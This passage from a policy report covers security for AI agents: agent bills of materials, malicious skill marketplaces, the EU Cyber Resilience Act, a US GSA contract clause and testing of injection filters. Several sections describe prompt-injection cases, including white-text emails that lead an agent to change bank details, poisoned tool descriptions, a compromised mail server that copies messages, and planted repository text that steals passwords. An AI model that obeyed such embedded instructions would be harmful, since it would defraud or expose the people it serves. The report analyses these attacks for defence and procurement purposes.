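| Dataset provenance | Public web pages and licensed text | Taken on trust |
| Infrastructure software | Libraries and operating system on the vendor's servers | Checkable by an assessor |
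| Security controls | Injection filter; approval before changes to bank details | Checkable by an assessor; the buyer can try a few cases |
| Security compliance | ISO 27001 certificate | Checkable by the buyer |
| Security metrics | Share of attacks blocked on a named benchmark | Checkable by an assessor who repeats the test |

The entries that someone must take on trust all concern the model supplier, so hiring a stricter auditor for the vendor would do little to verify them.

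### Proposals that record an agent's authority

Dutta and Moharir designed AgentRiskBOM to supplement other bills of materials with a record of what an agent is allowed to do. Its fields cover how autonomously the agent acts, what each tool can change, how much access the agent's credentials give, what it stores in memory, which actions need approval, whether there is an emergency stop, and what the logs contain.

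The AgentRiskBOM study filled in its record for 13 open-source agents and compared it with 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. The record had the fields a reviewer would need to notice every applicable category, while an existing type of bill of materials for AI models had them for 20.9%. This result is unsurprising because the researchers chose both the fields and the risks. It also measures whether a reviewer could notice a risk, not whether anyone prevented an attack.

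The completed records are more informative. Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools. Scores for how well investigators could reconstruct an incident averaged only 34.6 out of 100 for coding agents and 21.0 for agents that answer questions from retrieved documents. AgentRiskBOM's overall risk scores are less dependable. A second scoring formula ranked the agents in a similar order (correlation 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the two formulas gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time, so a buyer would do better to read the fields than to rely on the label.

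The Agent Skill Bill of Materials covers skills, which are third-party add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes a campaign in early 2026 in which attackers published hundreds of malicious skills on the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed. For each skill, Bhardwaj's record gives the name, version, hash, declared permissions, dependencies on other skills, known flaws and a trust score:

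trust = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history.

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. Provenance is 0 for an unsigned skill by an anonymous author, behaviour depends on a scan of the skill, community reflects how widely people use it, and history reflects past security problems. A skill with 0 for provenance and 1 for every other part would score 0.7, enough for the label "community verified". The skill's score is then multiplied by that of its least trusted dependency, so a dependency scoring 0.6 would lower it to 0.42.

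Bhardwaj tested the accompanying scanner, SkillFortify, on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. It flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills, including 21 of the 24 that contained prompt injection, and none of the harmless ones. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real skills would be a harder test, because legitimate ones often run programs and connect to the internet. Bhardwaj did not test whether the bill of materials helps anyone choose safer skills.

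Chu (2026) makes the third proposal, the Agent Bill of Materials, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. It would record the model, the origin and hash of the system prompt, the agent's initial memory, and each tool's version, permissions and last security review. Chu presents it as a concept and supplies a file format and a program that checks whether a record follows the format, but reports no trial on working agents. For a model whose file is secret, the supplier would issue a certificate tying the model's name to a specific version of its online service. The certificate could replace the "unknown" in the G7 hash field if the supplier is honest.

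The terms "Agent-BOM" and "agentic AIBOM" refer to quite different things. The Agent-BOM in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is built up while an agent runs, and links each action to the inputs, memories and reasoning that led to it. If the wholesaler's agent changed a customer's bank details, investigators could use such a record to trace the change back to the white-text email. Li and colleagues reconstructed four staged attacks on OpenClaw this way, which is promising but a small trial. In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026), an "agentic AIBOM" is an inventory that software agents help compile. A buyer should therefore ask for specific fields rather than an "agent BOM".

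### Undeclared changes

A bill of materials describes an agent at one moment. Dutta and Moharir use the term "agentic authority drift" for later changes in what an agent can do or is permitted to do, such as a new tool or a missing approval step. They made 33 such changes to their records, and their comparison program identified all of them. Because every change was in the records, the test shows only that software can compare two accurate records, not that anyone would notice a change the vendor never recorded.

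The vendor may not know about a change either. A model supplier can alter a hosted model without changing its name, and the change could make the agent more likely to follow instructions in a hostile email. The G7 list has elements for the model's version and the date of its last update, but the vendor's entries for them become outdated if the supplier doesn't disclose the change.

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. When an agent starts, it loads a description of each tool from that tool's server. Whoever controls the server can put instructions in the description, and the language model receives them before the user types anything.

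A tool's behavior can also change while its description stays the same. Chu describes a compromised MCP server for the email service Postmark that added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages, sending copies to the attacker. Chu's claim that such attacks are "structurally undetectable" without an Agent Bill of Materials seems overstated, because an email log could show the extra recipient. A different hash would show that the server's code had changed, but not that the new code was malicious. If another company hosts the server, the buyer cannot compute the hash.

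Bhardwaj proposes a lock file that stores the hash of each approved skill and compares it with the skill's contents at installation. This would catch a skill altered since its approval, but not an unchanged skill that fetches new instructions from a website each time it runs.

Small chances of change add up when an agent depends on several outside services. Suppose the wholesaler's agent uses one hosted model and five tool servers, and each has a 5% chance of an undeclared change in any month. If these chances are independent, the probability that the bill of materials is still accurate after three months is

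0.95^(6 × 3) ≈ 0.40.

A vendor can reduce this risk by running its own tool servers, using a fixed version of a model where the supplier offers one, and repeating its security tests on a schedule. Buyers can also use the contract to require notice of changes (covered two sections below), but a vendor can report only the changes it learns about.

### Tools and adoption

Most tools for making AI bills of materials describe models, not working agents. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an OWASP generator on 97,940 models that each had more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The generated files scored an average of 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7.

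Even that average overstates how complete the files are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields that every file had, such as its serial number. The section on how a model works, its limitations and its risks was only 19.51% complete on average. Just 211 files had a meaningful description of the model, and none had an entry for autonomy. The lack of autonomy entries is understandable, because how independently a model acts depends largely on the product built with it. But it means an agent's vendor cannot copy this information from the model's bill of materials.

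Language models can fill in missing information. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that copies facts such as training settings from development records and uses a language model to summarise code and documentation. They rated 91% of 124 fields in eight projects as perfect or good. The copied fields were consistently perfect, but the language model sometimes invented details in the fields it wrote. A buyer would want to know which fields a person had checked, because an invented limitation or safeguard may be as convincing as a real one.

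Tools that analyse agents differ widely in what they find. Wang and Hou's team ran four, including its own AgentFlow, on 100 open-source agent programs. Trusera's tool listed 3,615 items, but no agents, prompts or tools that an agent could call. Drako's found 141 agents and 194 callable tools and similar capabilities, but did not show which agents could use which capabilities. Cisco's listed 141 items and 22 relationships, while AgentFlow listed 2,295 items and 1,008 relationships.

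These counts do not show how many entries were correct. But the researchers did check 100 of AgentFlow's warnings that untrusted text could reach a powerful tool, and confirmed 73. Buyers could rarely use AgentFlow themselves, because it needs the agent's source code. It also handles only agents written in Python with one of five common frameworks.

There appears to be no public count of vendors that supply an SBOM for AI following the G7 list. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* brought the list to the attention of water utilities that are considering AI tools. Software support is at an early stage. OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI*, which translates the list's elements into a machine-readable vocabulary, is only at version 0.1.0.

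### Objections and replies

Few agent vendors seem to have commented publicly on these proposals, but the objections that vendors raised to ordinary SBOMs apply here too. The most obvious is secrecy, because a competitor could quickly copy a system prompt that may have taken months to write. Dutta and Moharir agree that a record requiring vendors to disclose all their prompts or credentials would fail in practice. AgentRiskBOM therefore uses hashes of prompts and lets authors mark fields as unknown. The wholesaler can use a hash to detect that the instructions have changed without seeing them, but not to find out whether the vendor removed the sentence about ignoring requests in emails. An assessor would still have to read the prompt in confidence to check that.

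A vendor could also object that a list of an agent's tools and approval steps would help attackers. This concern is more serious than for a list of libraries, because the record might show which harmful actions need no approval. As with an ordinary SBOM, vendors can limit the risk by giving the record only to customers. Attackers may learn some of this information anyway by sending the agent emails and watching what it does.

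The effort involved is a weaker objection, at least for vendors that build agents with common frameworks. AgentFlow took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a program. Keeping the record accurate takes more work, but vendors already need to know which tools their agents can use to keep them secure, even if they don't publish a list.

A more fundamental objection is that these records mostly contain a vendor's own claims. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue et al., 2025) proposes signing records of data, code and models so that others can detect tampering, but cautions that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure". A later section covers what signatures and hashes can prove.

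Even an unverified record of what an agent is allowed to do could be more useful to a small buyer than an ordinary SBOM. The wholesaler has no security staff and would not know what to do with an entry for log4j-core 2.14.1, but its owner would understand one saying that the agent can change bank details without approval, and could ask the vendor to turn that permission off.

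## The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The G7 list is voluntary, but the EU is making SBOMs and several other disclosures compulsory for most software and connected devices sold there. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (European Parliament and Council, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, 2024) is the broadest law of this kind and also requires the products themselves to be secure. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 11 December 2027.

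### Where the software runs

The Act covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It applies to any vendor that sells them in the EU, wherever the vendor is based. Whether it covers an AI agent depends mainly on where the agent runs. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarises the guidance on this that the European Commission published in July 2026. Under this guidance, browser extensions and other software that a customer installs are products, but software that a customer only reaches through a browser generally is not.

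With that rule alone, a vendor could avoid the Act by moving most of a product's work to its own servers. The Act therefore also covers "remote data processing", which must meet three conditions:

- it happens at a distance from the customer's device
- the product could not perform one of its functions without it
- the manufacturer developed the software for it, or took responsibility for its development

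The law firm CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* gives the example of server software that lets an app control a smart thermostat.

A coding agent that a programmer installs on a laptop to edit files and run commands is a product under the Act. If the agent cannot work without the vendor's servers, the vendor's software on those servers is part of the product too. The language model is probably also part of the product if the vendor developed it, but not if the vendor rents it from an independent supplier, because the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The vendor would still have to consider the risks of relying on that supplier.

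The wholesaler's agent runs on its vendor's servers. If employees use it only through a browser, it is generally outside the Act, even if the wholesaler is in the EU. If the vendor releases a phone app in which employees approve changes to bank details, the app is a product, and the server software that handles approvals is part of it. But the Act covers remote processing only where the app needs it, so the software that reads incoming email, where the white-text attack happens, might still be outside the Act.

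A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires medium-sized and large cloud providers to manage security risks across their organisations, but not to declare that a particular product is secure. A small vendor whose agent works only in a browser may be subject to neither law.

### What vendors must do, and who sees the evidence

From December 2027, a manufacturer must assess its product's security risks and meet the requirements relevant to those risks. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and it must include secure default settings, access controls and logs of important activity. The manufacturer must fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

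Several of these requirements resemble the wholesaler's safeguards. One is to protect data, commands and programs from manipulation the user has not authorised, which arguably includes prompt injection. But the requirements are general. The Act sets no minimum share of attacks a product must block, and it does not specifically require human approval for risky actions.

| Information | Who can see it |
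|---|---|
| Declaration that the product complies | Buyers |
| Instructions for secure use, a contact for reporting flaws and the end date of support | Buyers |
| Descriptions of flaws the vendor has fixed | The public |
| Risk assessment, test reports and SBOM | National authorities, on request |
| Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | National response teams and ENISA; the vendor must inform affected users separately |

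The SBOM belongs in the product's technical file. Buyers have no general right to it, and the Cyber Resilience Act specifies that manufacturers need not publish it. The Act leaves buyers free to set stricter conditions, so a large company could demand an SBOM in its contract. The wholesaler could also ask for one but would be less likely to get it.

The SBOM has to cover only "top-level dependencies", so even an authority may receive a short list. In the wholesaler's stock-control program, Log4j came in through a search library, so an SBOM that met this minimum could omit it. In its 2026 list, CISA calls for components at every depth. The Commission can specify the SBOM's format and contents in later rules.

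### What the CE mark means for software

Manufacturers already put the CE mark on toys and electrical goods to declare that they meet EU rules. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, software will need the mark too, either on its declaration of conformity or on the accompanying website. The product's class determines who assesses it before it can carry the mark.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
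|---|---|---|
| Default | Most software, probably including coding agents | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, identity management systems | The manufacturer, if it follows recognised standards or certification schemes; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection systems | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An outside body; the Commission can require a European certificate |

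A product's class depends on its core function, so a coding agent with a built-in password store would probably stay in the default class, while a web browser with a built-in agent would probably belong in class I.

For most software, the CE mark will be a self-attestation, so buyers who mistake it for an outside assessor's approval will trust it too much.

Vendors also lack the standards meant to translate the Act's general requirements into technical ones. A product that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply, but only once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. No standard for the Act had reached that stage by 27 July 2026, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article on the independent website cyberresilienceact.eu. The same site's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* reports that the Commission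 has requested about 41 standards. The two core ones were due by the end of October 2026, and the last are due on 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the main duties begin. If the standards for class I products are late, makers of those products may all need outside assessors at once, which would create the kind of bottleneck that threatened CMMC.

Agents change often, and some changes require a new assessment. A security fix usually does not, but an update may count as a "substantial modification" if it increases risk in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, for example by altering data flows or adding a connection that outsiders can reach. Giving the coding agent a tool for reading emails from strangers would plausibly qualify. The vendor would then have to assess the agent again, but would do this itself if the agent is in the default class.

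A manufacturer that breaks the security requirements or its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities can also order a product off the market. These measures don't compensate businesses for their losses, so a wholesaler that lost money to a fraudster would still depend mainly on its contract to recover the money.

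### Reporting within 24 hours

Manufacturers must already report actively exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the product that an attacker has used, and severe incidents. A severe incident can be an attack on the vendor itself that puts customers at risk, as when attackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' updates. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out that the reporting duty also covers products sold before the main requirements apply.

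Suppose attackers hide instructions in a public code repository that make a vendor's coding agent send them programmers' passwords. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to cover this. The vendor becomes aware of the attacks at 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 and releases a fix on 10 March. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the reporting deadlines.

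| Report | Deadline | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the vendor becomes aware | 9:00 on 2 March |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the vendor becomes aware | 9:00 on 4 March |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | 24 March |

For a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the fuller notification. The vendor files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, and the report goes to both ENISA and a national response team. That team forwards the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, but can delay doing so in exceptional cases.

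These rules are stricter than CISA's pledge, which let a vendor leave some serious flaws undisclosed. But the Act does not require a vendor to report a flaw that a researcher finds in good faith and no attacker has exploited. A vendor must report a flaw in another company's component only if attackers have exploited it in the vendor's own product.

Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was running by mid-September. The number of reports it received in its first months does not appear to be public. It will also be hard to tell whether vendors meet the first deadline, which runs from when an initial assessment makes the vendor reasonably certain that attackers have exploited a flaw. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform opened without a field for recording that time. An authority would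 have to reconstruct the time from the vendor's own records.

### The AI Act's cybersecurity article

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It refers to poisoned training data and to inputs designed to cause model errors, so it comes closer to covering prompt injection than anything in the Cyber Resilience Act does. But it applies only to certain uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify as high-risk, while one that updates delivery addresses probably would not.

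A vendor subject to both laws can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. Its risk assessment must then include AI-specific attacks. A recruitment agent that customers use only through a browser would have to comply with Article 15 of the AI Act but could not do so this way, because it is not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission may issue further guidance for manufacturers subject to several EU product laws, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

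The AI Act, as passed in 2024, applied Article 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that other EU laws already regulated from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, the main cybersecurity duties in the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act would begin nine days apart.

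### Objections from open-source developers and small firms

Open-source developers feared that the Act would make volunteers legally responsible for products they earn nothing from. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation, which runs the PyPI repository, warned that an early draft could make it liable for any product containing code it gave away.

Legislators largely accepted this objection. The final Act exempts people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for, and free software that its maker does not monetise. Foundations that support commercially used projects count as "stewards", which have lighter duties and face no fines. Manufacturers must check the free components they use, report flaws to the maintainers and share any fixes they write. If this rule had been in force in 2021, a company that fixed a flaw in Log4j for its own product would have had to offer the fix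 to the Log4j project.

Some boundaries are still unclear. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* objects that the Commission did not exempt organisations from being stewards when they give a project only incidental support, and that cloud services may face overlapping duties under the Act and NIS2. Companies that offer a free package alongside a paid service, as LiteLLM's maker does, have to work out whether the package counts as commercial.

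Small firms object mainly to the cost of risk assessments and documentation, which a large company can spread over many more sales. The Act lets them use a simplified form for the technical file and exempts micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* cites the guidance's 67 practical examples as further help. These measures make the paperwork easier, but a small firm still has to find and fix its product's flaws, which is reasonable to expect of any company whose agent can run commands on customers' computers. The complaint about timing is stronger, since the guidance came out less than seven weeks before reporting began.

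### What researchers could measure

Reporting began 15 months before manufacturers had to meet the security requirements, so the platform will hold data from before and after that change. Counting reports would be misleading because vendors that look harder for attacks will report more of them. The time from early warning to fix would be more useful. Researchers could also use products outside the Act as a comparison group, for instance to check whether installed agents improve faster than browser-only ones. However, many vendors use the same code for both, so improvements could spread to the comparison group and hide some of the Act's effect.

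Inspections could show how reliable the CE mark is. National authorities can carry out coordinated checks, known as sweeps, on a category of product. If they chose products at random and published the results, buyers would learn what share of manufacturers' declarations were wrong, and whether products assessed by outside bodies did better. Sweeps of products already under suspicion would exaggerate the failure rate.

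The authorities are also due to publish average support periods for each product category, and ENISA will report on security trends every two years. The Commission must evaluate the reporting platform by September 2028 and the whole Act by December 2030. Independent researchers may struggle to check these evaluations, because the SBOMs, technical files and vulnerability reports behind them are mostly confidential.

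## The US General Services Administration's AI contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other US agencies buy from, has written a clause for products that use language models. It requires vendors to report weakened safeguards and let the government test the product. A contract can cover an agent wherever it runs, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act mostly leaves out agents that customers use only through a browser. The vendor must want the sale enough to accept the buyer's terms, and the GSA has more bargaining power than almost any private company.

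### From first draft to class deviation

GSA released the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, shortly after the government broke with the AI developer Anthropic, which had sought limits on how agencies used its models. The draft barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that this ban targeted the vendor's own safety measures, such as system prompts and filters. The ban also conflicted with the draft's demand for truthful answers, because models refuse some questions that they cannot answer reliably.

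After industry objected, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and left the clause out of its spring contract update, as GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported. GSA released a second draft on 17 June. That draft dropped the ban on refusals, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and announced the final text on 28 September in memo RGO-2026-01.

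The final clause is a "class deviation", an approved departure from an agency's published purchasing rules that applies to a whole category of contracts. It took effect on 19 October and stays in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation, which would require another round of public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. The clause binds any vendor that signs a contract containing it, but GSA could drop it from future contracts with another memo, much as the White House withdrew the software attestation requirement.

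The final text differs from the March draft in several ways that matter for safeguards.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI capabilities of any kind | Products the government buys in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Suppliers with duties | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI system | Subcontractors that handle government data |
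| Foreign AI | Banned | Foreign-control requirements, with an exception for fully open models |
| Tools for government tests | The vendor must provide them | The vendor must make "best efforts" to provide them |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's share of the cost of removing a system after termination for cause | All reasonable costs, if the vendor broke the draft's "Unbiased AI Principles" | At most 25% of the affected order |

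The final clause explicitly covers agents, according to Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, so a vendor cannot use its online terms to undo what it promised in the contract.

### Notice of weakened safeguards

A vendor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes outputs less accurate or truthful, or increases bias. Zava (2026), a technology management writer, says in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects. Zava adds that the seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so the notice is not an advance warning.

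Suppose a federal agency uses the same agent as the wholesaler. On 1 March the vendor removes the sentence in the system prompt that tells the agent to ignore requests in emails. On 20 March the vendor finds in a test that hostile emails now succeed more often, and on 27 March it notifies the agency. If the vendor "identified" the weakening only when it saw the test result, it met the deadline, although the agency had used the weaker agent for 26 days. A vendor that never ran the test could claim it had nothing to report.

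The agency would struggle to detect a change that a vendor failed to report. It could compare its own test results from before and after the change, or hear from one of the vendor's employees. The clause also requires vendors to report their own material violations within 72 hours, but a vendor that hides a weakened safeguard will probably hide the violation too. If the agency finds out, it can stop using the product or end the contract. A vendor that knowingly billed for a product it had misdescribed could also face a False Claims Act case.

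Under the clause, the government gets more warning when a vendor replaces a model altogether. The vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. But most agent vendors use another company's model, and that company decides when to retire it. In that case, the vendor must pass on the supplier's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the new model.

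In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet model on 30 November. An agent vendor that took the full five business days to notify the agency would have done so on 7 October, leaving the agency 54 days to test the replacement. That is enough time for an agency that already has test cases, but perhaps not for one that has to write them first.

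### Testing, records and suspension

The government may run automated assessments of a product for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". This wording is broad enough to include prompt injection, which the March draft does not mention. According to Zava, the government can test the system as the vendor has configured it for government users. The results therefore reflect the product's permissions, filters and tools as well as the underlying model.

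The government can test a vendor's system without a triggering event, and a vendor that blocks a test cannot hide it. The government can also choose its own attacks. The March draft did not require the government to show vendors its benchmarks, and the law firm Alston & Bird describes similar secrecy in the June draft. Secret tests are harder for vendors to prepare for, but they also make it difficult for vendors to challenge a bad result or fix the underlying problem.

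If an agency sends an agent 200 hostile emails and none succeeds, it can be 95% confident that the success rate for emails of that kind is below about 1.5%, because a higher rate would produce 200 failures in a row less than 5% of the time (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). The agency would need staff to write the emails. It would also need test accounts, because a successful attack on the live system could change a real supplier's bank details. The clause gives agencies the right to test but does not require them to do so.

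For agents, vendors must also supply a summary of the actions the system took to reach its answer, the sources it retrieved and which human reviewers had access. Investigators could use this summary to trace a harmful change to its source. However, the duty applies only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions, so vendors that keep few logs have little to disclose. The clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

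The right to suspend is the clearest case of GSA changing the clause against vendors. Both drafts allowed suspension until the vendor had dealt with performance issues, whereas the final clause allows it "at any time", without showing that anything went wrong. Suspension is valuable for AI agents because it can stop an attack in progress, but it does not compensate the agency for any damage. The clause makes the vendor contribute to the cost of removing a system after a termination for cause, but on a $400,000 order that contribution could not exceed $100,000. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before such a termination.

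### Suppliers and open models

The main dispute was over suppliers. The March draft made the company holding the contract responsible for every firm that provided the AI system, including firms it had no subcontract with. The June draft assigned duties by role. It still applied to developers and operators outside the main contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected on behalf of contractors that companies building products from other firms' models cannot guarantee or disclose what only the model's developer controls.

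GSA largely adopted Nvidia's proposed principle that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". If an agent's vendor sends government emails to a hosted model, the model's supplier handles government data and takes on duties under the clause. If the vendor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never sees the emails and has no such duties. This is a sensible way to protect data, but it works less well for prompt injection, because a model that readily follows instructions in hostile text is equally dangerous on either company's servers. The vendor remains responsible for the product in both cases, but only the developer can retrain the model.

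Vendors must now use best efforts to vet these subcontractors, and can demonstrate compliance with documents, including attestations from the subcontractors. The wholesaler has only a website claim to support its sixth safeguard, the promise that the model supplier keeps no emails. An agency would receive a signed statement, but it still could not check the promise, so a breach would probably be discovered only through a leak or a whistleblower.

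Under a narrow exception, vendors do not have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to the makers of "fully open" models, whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets are all available for public inspection. They do have to pass them down to the makers of "open-weight" models, who publish the parameters but not the training code and data. Most popular downloadable models are only open-weight. The distinction makes some sense for security, since outsiders can search published training data for signs of tampering. But even a fully open model has to be tested to find out how it will respond to a hostile email.

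### Reactions to the final text

Contractors wanted more changes than they got. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had serious objections to the June draft, and that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed some of the June revisions but asked for a phased start (PSC, 2026). After the final text appeared, the Alliance for Digital Innovation acknowledged "many improvements" but still expected parts of the clause to discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

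Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, was more positive. Tillipman considered the "unbiased AI principles" technically and contractually unworkable and welcomed the removal of most references to them (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). GSA also adopted something close to Tillipman's test for when records of how the government uses an AI system count as protected data.

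Civil liberties groups worried that the government could use its testing and suspension rights for political ends. It may test for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation did not know exactly what that meant, and feared that officials could use it to reject vendors whose products they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for this than earlier ones. The concern also affects security, because a vendor that fears a politically motivated suspension has a reason to reveal as little as possible, including about its safeguards.

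### FedRAMP and the 20x reform

The clause mainly covers a product's behaviour and its use of government data. FedRAMP, the government's authorisation programme for cloud services, covers the security of the cloud service the product runs on. The programme dates from 2011 and is run by GSA. A vendor documents how its service meets a set of controls from a NIST catalogue. The middle of the programme's three levels has more than 300 controls. An outside assessor, usually hired by the vendor, tests the controls. An agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and other agencies can reuse the evidence.

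This process is slow, and its documents soon go out of date. In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, which is intended to replace much of the written description with automated evidence that vendors keep current. For example, administrators are required to log in with multi-factor authentication. Under the older approach, a vendor describes its policy and an assessor checks it periodically, while under 20x a program can query the login system every day and report any administrator account that lacks multi-factor authentication. If someone turns it off at a random point in the year, a yearly check finds this after six months on average, and a daily check finds it by the next day.

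Automated evidence is better than SOC 2 reports and three-year certificates at showing that a control is still running, but a daily check of settings would not show how well an injection filter works. If the vendor writes the check, an assessor should examine its code as well as its results.

In August 2025 FedRAMP began to prioritise AI services, mainly chat assistants for routine use by federal workers. This could shorten the wait for AI products, but an agent that edits records unattended poses risks that a chat assistant does not. The number of services approved and the speed of approval measure the efficiency of FedRAMP 20x but not its effect on safety. A better measure of safety would be how long serious flaws stay unpatched in services approved through each route. Researchers would have to allow for selection bias, since the first companies in 20x volunteered.

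### What a private buyer could copy

Notice of weakened safeguards is probably the easiest term for a private buyer to copy. A vendor that sells to the government already has to identify these changes and write the notices, so sending them to other customers would take little extra work. A private buyer could also ask for the 30 days' notice that the March draft required before a vendor added a supplier or materially changed an existing one. European privacy law already requires many vendors to tell customers in advance about new companies that will process personal data, so this request should not surprise them.

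Testing rights take more bargaining power to obtain. A vendor may reasonably refuse to let thousands of customers attack shared servers, and a small buyer could not write a good set of attacks anyway. The wholesaler could ask for a test account with the same configuration as its live agent, or join other customers in paying for one independent test. Zava advises buyers to try out such rights during a pilot. The buyer runs a test on the production system and retrieves one record of an agent's actions to see what is missing, since a vendor that cannot produce the record then is unlikely to produce it after an attack.

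A private buyer can stop using an agent at any time but may have to keep paying for it. For that buyer, the useful equivalent of the government's right to suspend is a right to leave without penalty, with a refund of prepaid fees, if the vendor weakens a safeguard or fails to give notice. Only the largest customers could demand that their terms override the vendor's standard ones, but others may benefit indirectly. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) advised contractors facing an earlier set of federal disclosure rules to write the same requirements into their own contracts with model developers. If enough contractors do, developers may find it simpler to give every customer the same documents.

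A buyer also has to decide which safeguards to ask the vendor to warrant. A vendor can guarantee a control that ordinary software enforces, such as preventing the agent's account from changing bank details until an employee approves. No careful vendor would guarantee that its agent resists every prompt injection, but it could warrant that it ran a named test on the current version and reported the result accurately, and promise to repeat the test whenever the model changes. "Reasonable efforts" and "best efforts", which appear throughout GSA's clause, are much weaker promises because the buyer has to show that the vendor did not try hard enough. One firm promise about customers' bank details would therefore protect the wholesaler better than many promises of effort.

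## Tests and certificates for AI agents

A contract can require a vendor to run a named test and report the result, but the buyer still has to work out what the result means. Suppose the wholesaler's vendor advertises that its filter "blocks 99% of prompt injections". Real claims are similar. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported two scores for its GPT-6 Sol model in October 2026. The model scored 99.99% against direct injections, which a user types, and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in content the model reads. The lower score is the relevant one for an agent that reads email from strangers.

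### Testing a claim of 99%

Before anyone can test the vendor's claim, the vendor has to define what counts as a blocked attack. It could mean that the filter caught the email, or that the customer's bank details stayed the same. The vendor also has to report false alarms, because a filter that stopped every email would block 100% of prompt injections. If the wholesaler receives 200 genuine emails a day and the filter stops 2% of them, four customers a day get no reply.

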